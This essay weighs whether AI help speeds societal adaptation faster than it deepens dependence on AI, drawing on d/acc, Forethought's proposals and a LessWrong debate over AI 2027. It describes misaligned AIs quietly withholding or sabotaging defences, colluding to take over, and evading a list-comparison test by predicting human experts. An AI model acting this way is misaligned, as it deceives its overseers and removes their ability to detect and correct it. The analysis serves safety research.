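# Whether AI Help Speeds a Society's Adaptation Faster Than It Deepens Dependence on AI

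## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Societal adaptation to artificial intelligence (AI) means changing laws, infrastructure and habits to reduce the harm that AI systems do once people have them. AI can help, for example by searching software for flaws before criminals find them or by drafting rules for an understaffed regulator. But a society that depends on this help has more to lose if the help stops or turns out to be untrustworthy. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about which effect is larger.

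The disagreement is sharpest over takeover by a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Critics of heavy AI use hold the lowered-threshold thesis, that the more a society depends on AI, the less capable a misaligned AI must be to take control. A model that already schedules the electricity supply and writes the security patches has access to both without breaking in. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that fairly limited systems can become hard to control once people connect them to consequential decisions, and that dependence makes switching AI off disruptive. They also hold that delegating to AI does not by itself mean losing control. People may keep the means to replace a system, and switching it off is less disruptive where they have retained expertise and tested fallbacks, which are other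 ways to perform a function, prepared in advance for when the usual AI is out of use.

The resilience reply is that societies adapt by noticing trouble, responding to it and rebuilding what they have lost. With AI help, they may do this quickly enough that dependence never becomes a vulnerability. Assessing this claim requires two quantities. Adaptation time is the time from the first sign of a problem to a working response in wide use. Dependence is how much worse a function performs, and for how long, if the AI behind it disappears or loses its users' trust. Heavy use of AI could easily shorten adaptation time and increase dependence.

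### Adaptation: avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't count as adaptation because it changes the capability, and neither does releasing it to fewer customers, because that changes the spread. The paper compares this distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway.

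They argue for more adaptation because control over capabilities weakens with time. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, and small teams can remove the safeguards cheaply. Sooner or later a capability becomes widely available, and the remaining option is to reduce the harm it does.

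The paper describes harm as a series of steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation targets the last three steps. In the paper's example of spear phishing, a criminal sends messages tailored to particular employees to trick them into giving up access to a company's systems. Measures to avoid the harmful use make it harder or riskier to attempt. The company can hide its staff's names and contact details, or the state can make punishment a credible threat. Measures to defend make the messages that still arrive less likely to cause harm. The company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspect mail, and lets only a handful of people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. Measures to remedy limit the damage if the thief gets in. An arms manufacturer, for example, can plant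 false documents among the real ones beforehand, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files gets less out of them.

Choosing and updating such measures takes a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses the risks, then does the same for possible responses, then puts some of them in place and measures whether they work, which leads back to the first step. In the phishing case, a company might learn that a new model writes unusually convincing phishing messages, compare staff training with tighter access rules, adopt one, and count how many employees still fall for a test message. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to run this cycle "resilience".

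The cycle does not guarantee quick adaptation. The paper notes that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and warns that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can put solutions in place. Road safety is a more encouraging precedent, though cars had been on the roads for more than half a century before deaths began to fall. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay by one of the paper's authors, that fall began around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

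Both sides of the dispute over dependence can find support in the 2024 paper. It recommends that governments reward companies for building defensive AI and giving defenders access to it. But one of its three example threats is loss of control to AI decision-makers, which begins with ordinary reliance. Institutions hand over decisions because the AI seems more efficient. Its work then becomes too difficult for people to supervise unaided, so the institutions bring in AI auditors and rely on those as well. The paper's countermeasures include limits on automation in high-stakes fields and human approval of certain decisions, both of which would slow the use of AI. The paper presents all of these countermeasures as illustrations and makes no claim about their merits.

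The same ambiguity appears when researchers try to measure resilience. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts a country's indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity (absorbing and recovering from a shock) and adaptive capacity (changing policies and systems over the longer term). For cyber risks, it suggests counting national reliance on digital services as a vulnerability and AI-driven threat prediction as a form of adaptive capacity. A country that handed its network defence to AI would arguably score higher on both vulnerability and adaptive capacity.

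### Defensive acceleration and the objection to it

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the proposal to speed up technologies that protect people ahead of those that help attackers or concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the idea in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) reported that the essay was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. P2P Foundation's *Defensive Accelerationism* describes d/acc as a counterweight to effective accelerationism, the view that technology should advance without restriction. Buterin also uses the "d" to stand for "decentralization" or "differential", where "differential" means speeding up some technologies while being cautious about others. Bernardi and colleagues cite the essay in support of defensive AI. They hope the balance will shift towards defence if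 defenders get the strongest models first and use them to find and repair software flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection before the proposal was made, in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that training searches through many possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Some of these might be ways of seeking influence for its own sake. Once a system understands the world well enough, seeking influence would score as well as honest service, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence, so developers could not tell the two apart by their scores. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he gives a reason for hope. Training modifies successful systems step by step, so it might settle on roughly the right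 behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending.

Christiano uses the term "immune systems" for attempts to suppress influence-seeking, and argues that they work only while the suppressor knows or understands something that the influence-seeker does not. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the immune system must itself be automated, and it then comes under the same pressure towards influence-seeking as the systems it guards against. A society can reach a point where it could no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a cause, such as similar training. Past that point, influence-seekers gain more from the aftermath of a breakdown than from good behaviour. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, and thinks that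 reducing dependence beforehand might be very expensive. Adaptation may also have a drawback, because a society that is good at stopping small failures early may never have the medium-sized one that would have alarmed it into action.

This argument is based on how training works, with no experiment to support it. The step most open to challenge is the claim that the immune system loses its advantage. People could keep an advantage over a cleverer system wherever they can demand checkable output, meaning AI work they can test for correctness without trusting the model that produced it. How much defensive work is checkable is an empirical question, and the answer may differ a good deal between, say, a software patch and advice on emergency legislation.

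Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the objection a different basis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies gradually, without a sudden seizure of power, as AI takes over the work and decisions for which economies, states and cultures have until now needed people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a partly sympathetic reply, highlights the point that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, a constraint that disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related path in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience, and with it the ability to adapt, until a triggering event causes a collapse it cannot recover from.

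*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts, pointing out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted AI progress alongside gradual human disempowerment. That assumption leaves little room for a society to notice the drift and change course, as the resilience reply predicts it will. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such paths still rely on AI being misaligned, and that they are much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. If that is right, the hard test for AI-assisted adaptation is a crisis caused by a misaligned model.

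### What the 2026 international assessment reports

The fullest official survey of AI as a means of resilience is a chapter by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. It defines resilience more broadly than the 2024 paper does, as the ability to resist a shock, keep working while it lasts, recover afterwards and adapt. The chapter says that AI can strengthen resilience. AI systems help to spot unusual activity on networks, classify malicious software and block phishing. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled real attempts to exploit one in 2025. The chapter also describes AI as promising for converting old, insecure code into safer forms, detecting biological threats early, and supporting government functions when officials are overwhelmed.

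It is less clear how much these uses help on balance. The hazard the chapter discusses most is dual use, since a tool that finds flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers. According to one study it cites, offence already has the advantage in biosecurity, and AI may increase it. The chapter describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI-related harms. Spending is also small. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for safeguarding societal systems total at most £4 million, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money is meant to support.

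Bengio and colleagues also have a term for the outcome the critics fear, "passive loss of control," in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance. One of their measures for absorbing a shock is to keep people in the loop so that critical functions continue when AI systems fail, but this works only if those people still know how to do the job.

### Why one fast stage is not enough

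Adaptation happens in stages, and AI may not speed up all of them. In an invented example, finding a problem takes 10 days, devising a fix takes 20, and rolling it out widely takes 60, so the adaptation time is 90 days. If AI makes finding the problem ten times faster, that stage shrinks from 10 days to 1, and the total falls to 81. Even finding the problem instantly would only reduce the total to 80. Doubling the speed of the rollout alone would reduce it to 60.

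If a stage takes up a share *f* of the total time, and AI makes that stage *s* times faster, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). When *f* is small, even a very large *s* changes the total little. The formula is only a first approximation, because stages can overlap and many newly found problems can lengthen the queue for fixes.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human and institutional responses may not get faster as AI progress speeds up, which is a reason to expect the slow stages to stay slow. Understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years, and workers may lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. However, they also note that rapid progress could jolt governments into reform, and better AI forecasting could give governments earlier notice. Earlier notice helps more than adding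 up the time each stage takes would suggest, because a forecast can let the response begin before any harm occurs.

### When the help is unavailable

Speed is half of the matter; the other half is what happens if the help fails. Let T0 be the adaptation time of a society that never took up AI for the purpose, T1 the time with AI that works, and T2 the time when a society used to AI must do without it. T2 may well exceed T0, because the society has let go of staff, skills or equipment that it would otherwise have kept. In AI research itself, Chan and colleagues suggest, people who no longer do the hands-on work could lose the detailed understanding that they need to catch errors. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is unusable when a problem arises. The expected adaptation time of the society that relies on AI is then

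(1 − *q*) × T1 + *q* × T2

and this is shorter than T0 only when

*q* < (T0 − T1) / (T2 − T1).

The numerator is the time AI saves when it works. The denominator measures dependence as the number of extra days adaptation takes once the AI is gone. With invented values of 90 days for T0, 30 for T1 and 180 for T2, the limit is 60/150, or 0.4. If the AI is unusable one time in ten, the expected time is 45 days, half of what the society without AI needs. If it is unusable half the time, the expected time is 105 days, and the society would have adapted faster had it never started using AI. A T1 of 30 days is optimistic, because even if AI made finding and fixing instant, it would still have to halve the 60-day rollout described above.

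In this example, preparing fallbacks raises the limit more than speeding up the AI does. Making the AI infinitely fast, so that T1 is zero, raises the limit only from 0.4 to 0.5, while fallbacks that cut T2 from 180 days to 120 raise it to about 0.67. If the society can still do without AI as well as before, so that T2 equals T0, the limit is 1, and using AI shortens the expected time at any *q* below certainty. The advocates' best case is therefore one in which people use AI heavily and also maintain the old capacity, which takes resources. A society that has let that capacity lapse can no longer achieve T0 when a crisis arrives, so its adaptation time will be T1 or T2.

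All this treats *q* as a fixed number, like the failure rate of a generator. That may be good enough for outages and disputes with suppliers. But when a misaligned model causes the crisis, the misalignment is also a reason for the AI to be unusable. Operators may shut down the suspect model and others with similar training, for fear of correlated failure. Or they may leave a model running while it is withholding, which means failing to report or produce something useful when it could have. Withholding can be worse than a shutdown, because nobody turns to the fallback until someone notices, and that delay adds to T2. If Christiano is right about timing, the failure will also tend to come when other things are already going wrong.

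An average can hide the most dangerous cases, as another invented example shows. Suppose that 98 out of 100 problems are ordinary, with *q* at 0.05, and that misaligned models cause the other two, with *q* at 0.9. Overall *q* is about 0.07, far below the limit of 0.4, and the average adaptation time is about 40 days. But in the two cases that could end in a takeover, the expected time is 165 days, nearly twice what the society without AI would have needed. A long record of quick, successful adaptation with AI help would be almost no evidence of how the society would handle those two.

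An advocate can fairly object that 0.9 is a guess and that there are ways to lower it. People can still use output they can check, even if they suspect the model that produced it, although checking the output cannot reveal what the model withheld. A society that runs an open-weight model on its own machines removes the risk that a supplier will cut off access, but not the risk of a fault in the weights.

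Averages also mislead when there is a deadline, and takeover probably has one. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks could do permanent damage if they go unchecked even temporarily. Suppose the society has 100 days to respond before the damage is irreversible. Without AI it needs 90 days and always meets the deadline. With AI and a *q* of 0.1, it needs 30 days nine times in ten and 180 days otherwise. Its expected time is 45 days, half what it needs without AI, but it misses the deadline one time in ten. If the deadline is 60 days instead, the society without AI always fails, while the one that relies on AI succeeds nine times in ten. So the critics' case is strongest for deadlines between T0 and T2, and the advocates' for deadlines between T1 and T0. If a crisis does its damage in under 30 days, none of these responses is fast enough, and only defences already in place can help.

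## The 2025 argument over defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin bases his case for defensive acceleration on the balance between attack and defence. Where defence is easy, he argues, people are safer and can govern themselves more freely, because they need no strong central power to protect them. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains have helped a very decentralized state to survive. He sorts defensive technology into four kinds: physical (such as infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break), biological (such as air filters and quick vaccines), cyber, and information defence, which helps people judge what they read and hear. Reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is more easily in cyber defence, such as when a thief empties a digital wallet, than in information defence, where people argue about whether a post is misleading.

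Buterin also observes that new technology often fixes problems caused by the previous generation of technology, but only if people set out to fix them, as they did with the ozone layer. His examples, which include smog, built up over decades and left time for a response, while an AI takeover might leave much less.

The idea soon attracted some money. In 2024 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Buterin on its podcast and promoted a programme for founders of defensive-technology companies. The programme paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in the company.

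*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), a follow-up from that January, took up the objection Buterin had found most compelling, which came from AI safety researchers. They said good defences might take half a century to build, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, another three. In that case, speeding up good technology is not enough, and someone must also slow down the dangerous kind. Buterin proposed two ways to buy time. The first was legal liability, which he would extend even to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks into while doing catastrophic harm, so that everyone has a reason to secure their systems. If liability proved too weak, he would add an emergency brake that stops industrial AI chips unless three international bodies sign a permit every week. It could cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two.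 He called both measures stopgaps, because a program that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

The time gained would go into defences against the main ways an AI might take over, which are hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. Buterin wanted technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people, or good AIs, are in charge. An air filter meets that standard fairly easily, but an AI adviser meets it only if its users can check the advice.

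### Forethought's case for building tools early

Two months later, the research organisation Forethought proposed a set of tools that are all AI applications. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sorts them into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, help people foresee dangers and judge how to respond. Coordination tools help rival groups reach agreements and keep them. For instance, an AI arms inspector could examine a sensitive site without leaking its secrets. Risk-targeted tools address particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or screening for pandemic pathogens.

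Companies will build many of these tools anyway, and Forethought doubts that anyone could bring a key one forward by decades. But markets have gaps and take time to fill them. Extra effort might gain only weeks or months for a profitable or fashionable tool, and perhaps years for a neglected one. Small gains can matter because they may change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose AI able to design a dangerous virus will arrive in month 20, and a screening system that would stop its misuse in month 23. If extra effort speeds up the screening system by four months, it will arrive a month before the AI instead of three months after.

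To get such gains, Forethought suggests collecting training data, writing benchmarks, building software around existing models and persuading companies to reserve computing power for protective work. It also suggests that developers design the interface and win an institution's confidence before any model is good enough for the task. People could then start using the tool as soon as a capable model exists, which would shorten the slow rollout stage.

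Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describe the plan as defensive acceleration specialized to AI. Forethought prefers speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones, mainly because anyone can build a tool without permission, whereas a delay fails if a single competitor carries on. It warns that the work could come to nothing, since the market may catch up or a new generation of models may make the tool obsolete, and that some tools, such as those that automate research, could speed up AI in general. It still thinks that around 30% of the people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should focus on this now.

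Several of these tools depend on trust in the model behind them. Forethought writes of "sufficiently trusted" forecasters, and would let AI enforce parts of a treaty only if the AI were robust enough. The main dispute that summer became whether anyone would have such a model in a crisis.

### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, prompted the argument. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, race to build superintelligence, and both produce misaligned models. The models combine into one system, Consensus-1, which fills the countryside with factories and solar panels until people obstruct its expansion. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through the major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends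 drones to kill the survivors.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, sets aside how soon such AI might arrive and disputes the scenario's ending. He objects that only one side improves. In the scenario, cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029, yet humanity's defences in 2030 are roughly what they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can also have put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings.

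Buterin estimates that better air, from filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps, might cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4. Immediate test results that lead infected people to stay home might cut it by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. The product of these factors is 18. Buterin gives the total as "perhaps 10-20x" and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

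An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, a person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others. Dividing that by 18 gives between 0.7 and 1, so the outbreak dies out or at most holds steady. Dividing by 10 gives between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles still spreads, but more slowly. For measles, the claim holds only towards the top of Buterin's range.

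It also requires nearly everyone to adopt the measures. Suppose each measure reaches only half of the transmission it could prevent, independently of the others. Better air then leaves 62.5% of transmission instead of 25%, a reduction by a factor of 1.6. The tests reduce transmission by a factor of 1.5 and the immune boost by a factor of 1.2. Together they reduce it by a factor of about 2.9, which would stop very little. Most of the benefit comes from equipping the second half of the buildings, which depends more on money and labour than on invention.

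Buterin doesn't claim that people would fare well in such a war. He admits that his measures do nothing against mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), though he thinks neither would give the AI a sudden, complete victory. He also argues that humans don't need to be able to win. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high probability that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Continuous genetic sequencing of environmental samples would help, since a weapon that depends on spreading unnoticed fails once detected.

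Buterin says all this depends on three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare a defence.

The first, he says, depends on choices that governments have yet to make. He is more optimistic about the second than most security specialists are, as he acknowledges. In the short term, a superhuman bug-finder that only attackers have would find a great many flaws. But if such tools are openly available, developers can run them before releasing any software and fix the flaws, leaving attackers little to find in critical systems. Some bugs would survive, either because people find it hard to say what they want a program to do or because nobody bothers to secure unimportant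 code. Buterin thinks neither problem applies to the systems that keep people alive. His supporting evidence, a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, is weak and comes from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile. His argument that developers can search first is better, but it applies only to code that someone maintains and can update, and plenty of important machinery runs on code that nobody maintains.

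For the third precondition, Buterin wants a less uniform media landscape and AI that runs on people's own devices and acts in their interests. A person alone would lose an argument with a superintelligent persuader, but might resist with help from an AI analyser that is nearly as capable. An app in Taiwan already does a small part of this by checking messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. Getting such tools to everyone would take too long on the scenario's schedule, so he would settle at first for reaching politicians, civil servants and programmers in key positions.

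His general advice is to "armor the sheep," making potential targets harder to hurt, rather than hunt down all the wolves. Finding every attacker requires surveillance of everyone, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Protecting the targets gives the AI no such weapon. He still thinks alignment research and slowing down superintelligence are good, and he presents the whole argument as speculative.

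### Whether the AIs would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, and commented on it passage by passage. He conceded that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, that hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier, and that it was a mistake to treat one dominant, supposedly aligned AI as the only way forward. He also suspected that a real takeover would be messier than the one in the scenario. He disagreed in part about the sheep, arguing that armour is preferable where it works, but that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because dressing everyone in body armour isn't feasible. He considered superintelligence a similar case and thought the most important thing was for the most powerful AIs at any time to be aligned.

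Abram Demski, another participant in the LessWrong thread, stated the central objection most directly. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they would also develop the new defensive technologies. If a defence threatened the takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Buterin's argument requires many independent centres of AI, and Demski doubted that even hundreds of companies would be enough, since they would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

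This argument from withholding requires only that AIs do poor work, or none, on a few projects out of thousands, without attacking anyone or breaking a rule. Tom Davidson, whose replies were the most optimistic in the thread, asked whether an AI could do this without being detected. Kokotajlo thought it would be easy and compared the situation to OpenAI's. If the company's leaders cared greatly about preventing concentrations of power, he said, they would be developing better ways to govern their own company and lobbying to make these mandatory for everyone. He said they are not doing so, and that hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions because people disagree about what the company ought to do. He argued that OpenBrain's AIs could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects except the ones that would stop them, and that some employees would grow suspicious, but too few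 to force a change.

The analogy works because neglect has many innocent explanations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave examples of neglect in the same thread, though he said he had not yet read Buterin's essay. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that chatbot conversations cause or reinforce), and why nobody had built it before the harm appeared. He added that even after Covid-19, governments neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic.

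Yudkowsky's point holds even if no AI is misaligned. People had the means to build such defences and mostly did not, so anyone who claims that defensive AI will stay ahead has to explain who would pay for it and why. A few examples cannot show how often this happens, and in software security, where customers pay for protection, companies do build defences in advance. Forethought accepts the pattern and proposes to correct it by directing money and people to tools that the market neglects. But the pattern also makes withholding harder to spot, because one more missing defence does not stand out where societies routinely leave useful ones unbuilt.

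### How much a six-month lag matters

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his reading of the scenario, the leading companies spend 2028 buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors. He therefore saw no contradiction between the scenario's medical breakthroughs and its missing defences. New technology would be plentiful, but nearly all of it would come from two power centres whose AIs were working together.

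If a friendly rival did survive, he feared that being six months behind would be fatal during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. The stronger system might find an attack that the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its countermeasures. He would be less worried if several companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had trustworthy AI. But he expected the extra work of aligning a model to delay its developer by more than three months, so the company with trustworthy AI would tend to fall too far behind.

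Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. But slow construction helps the defender only if the defences take less time to build than the attack, or if work on them started earlier. If, for example, a misaligned AI needed 36 months to build the factories and robots that would let it do without people, a defender who started six months later and needed 24 months to fit filters and sensors would be ready in month 30. If the defences also took 36 months, they would be ready in month 42, which is too late. The condition may well hold for air filters. It is less clear that it holds for the conventional war Kokotajlo had in mind when he wrote that France could secure its power grid against superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots from the American and Chinese economies.

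The lag also matters less for work that is already finished. If a ventilation system was installed before anyone had reason to doubt the AI that planned it, and engineers have measured the airflow, it will keep cleaning the air whatever that AI's aims turn out to be. A loyal analyser, by contrast, has to keep up with the persuader month by month. Kokotajlo's strongest criticism is of this part of Buterin's plan. In the scenario's race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so people who run a model at home can't rely on its loyalty either. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, thought it mattered more whether people could test a model for alignment by 2028, because if they could, the misaligned AIs would have to hide the testing method, perhaps for a long time.

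### Davidson's comparison test

Davidson rejected the claim that withholding would be invisible and proposed a way to detect it. Suppose OpenBrain's employees want good defences, if only for their own survival. They ask Agent-1, an early model in the scenario, for the 50 most promising defensive projects, while human experts independently draw up their own list of 50. If the experts have a great idea that Agent-1 missed, that is some evidence that the model is withholding. The company could then train it against such omissions, in the hope that it learns not to withhold in general. Withholding is therefore risky for an AI, because the retraining might also remove its hidden aims.

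An omission is weaker evidence of dishonesty if an honest model would be likely to make it too. If an honest model overlooks each of the 50 ideas on the experts' list with a probability of 0.3, it misses 15 on average, and chance typically shifts that number by about three in either direction. A model that leaves out the one project that would stop it, but is honest about the other 49, misses 15.7 on average. That difference is too small for anyone to tell the two models apart by counting omissions.

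Checking only for the decisive idea works better. A withholding model always leaves it out, and an honest one leaves it out 30% of the time. If the idea is missing, a 10% suspicion of withholding should rise to about 27%, which justifies further investigation but hardly a shutdown. If the idea is so obvious that an honest model would leave it out only 1% of the time, the suspicion should rise to about 92%. The test is therefore good at catching crude withholding, where the model leaves out something that any competent adviser would mention.

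A model that expects the test can avoid this by including everything it predicts the experts might come up with and withholding only the ideas beyond them. The test still stops the model from hiding defences that people know about, but the experts' own list would have supplied those anyway. It can't detect when the model withholds ideas that only the AI could have had, which are the reason for asking it. Training against omissions might also teach the model to predict the experts rather than to be forthcoming, and the test results would look the same.

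So the test becomes less effective as models surpass human experts. Davidson described it for Agent-1, whereas Kokotajlo's replies concern Agent-5 and its successors, which are far more capable than any person. Both could be right about the models they discuss. A developer might well catch an early model that withholds clumsily, and could then change how it trains later ones.

Comparing lists also tests only a model's ideas, not how well it carries them out. Demski had allowed that a defence might be poor as well as missing, and a model could rank a vaccine platform first and then do mediocre work on it. Detecting that requires trials of the finished product, which are slower and vary by field. Some products can be checked more strictly than others, although Thane Ruthenis argued in the thread that a superintelligence could poison even tools that come with mathematical proofs.

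The other difficulty is getting anyone to run the test and act on it. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would make the effort, and was unsure how much it would help. Kokotajlo applied the test to present-day OpenAI. He thought that if outside experts listed the ten best steps the company could take against a dangerous concentration of power, it would quite possibly be taking none of them, and he saw no public outcry about that. Lukas Finnveden answered that the outcome depends on who complains. He argued that a few non-profits would achieve little, but the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a substantial effect. He considered a company's staff facing its own AI to be more like the second group. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all want defences and distrust the model, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trust the model and worry about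 competitors, terrorists and China, while a few employees are uneasy.

### Whether several misaligned AIs would cooperate

Buterin's hope for a balance of power depends on AIs from different developers checking one another. Finnveden thought these checks could fail even if the AIs' histories had nothing in common. If there are several superintelligences and all of them are misaligned, each has a reason to join the others in overthrowing humanity and dividing the gains, and the ability to arrange it. He supported attempts to make such collusion harder, but thought preventing every opportunity for it would become extremely difficult as the AIs grew more capable.

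Davidson asked why an AI would make a deal with other AIs rather than with people. A single defector could expose all the rest, and people have something to offer. They can use legal institutions to make promises they intend to keep, whereas an AI that is plotting to break the law and deceive people gives its fellow plotters little reason to trust it. He compared this to revolutions, whose leaders often turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law. The offer would not have to be enormous, because an AI that benefits less from each additional resource might prefer a safe, modest share to a gamble on a large one. Another participant had noted that one AI might do better by taking 80% of everything from a grateful humanity than by splitting it three ways with its rivals.

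Finnveden agreed that the outcome was uncertain but was not reassured. He thought AIs in wide use would probably find some way to communicate, and that they could avoid relying on promises by ensuring that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. Beyond some level of capability, he argued, people would probably be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Even if offering AIs large shares of future resources would prevent a takeover, he put the chance that humans would make the offer below one half. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not. But he maintained that a few people would be enough to make a credible offer, and that evidence of a plot might be simple enough for anyone to understand, such as an experiment showing that a model knew an answer and withheld it.

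The participants in this exchange reasoned almost entirely about agents that did not exist, and none of them cited an experiment. The point that matters most for adaptation is that if one AI can gain by exposing another, withholding a defence becomes harder to sustain, because every AI that knows about it has to stay silent. But informing works only if people can check the accusation, since a misaligned AI could also accuse an honest one.

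### The dispute in 2026 and the assumptions behind it

A year later, Buterin was arguing with Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*. In *Against SURA*, Alexander had criticized the position that people at AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", meaning resign and warn the public. He wanted to leave room for what he called Plan C, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is in practice the same plan as an openly nationalist race, since both assume that the good side must build such AI first. He said he had only medium confidence in his views.

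Buterin's alternative continues his 2025 position. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he called for open access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, so that safety would not depend on one laboratory's lead. An earlier report, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), also lists splitting up models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how they behave. In May, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) had also discussed the risks of over-reliance in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, along with "sanctuary technology", which provides safety without taking away people's freedom to act.

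Alexander's position is closer to Buterin's than Plan C suggests. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the essay but notes that Alexander still supports a worldwide pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Buterin in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Buterin wrote in 2025 that superintelligence in ten years is less risky than in three. Both men would like more time, but they differ over what to do if nobody agrees to a pause.

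Much of the disagreement is about whether a trustworthy model will exist near the frontier. Buterin wants to spread AI widely enough that no single actor gets far ahead. That would give the leading model rivals, but it cannot make any of them trustworthy or rule out the models failing together. Davidson drew a narrower conclusion that is less vulnerable to this problem. If one laboratory might succeed at alignment while the others fail, merging them all into a single project is a mistake, because it could leave defenders without the one model they could use. Kokotajlo predicts just that loss, forecasting mergers and alignment work that takes substantial resources. Which of them is right depends partly on how large the gaps between companies turn out to be, which can be measured. It also depends partly on whether anyone can tell a trustworthy model from one that behaves well when tested, and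 there is no accepted way to measure that.

The other assumption concerns whether anyone would notice an AI withholding defensive ideas. Kokotajlo thinks people will mistake missing defences for ordinary neglect, while Davidson thinks a determined organisation could notice them. Davidson's test compares the AI's ideas with a list that people write without its help, so it needs people who can write that list and recognise a great idea. An organisation that has handed its defensive research to AI and let its experts go can still ask the model for 50 ideas, but it has nothing to compare them with.

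## Project Glasswing: finding software flaws faster than they are fixed

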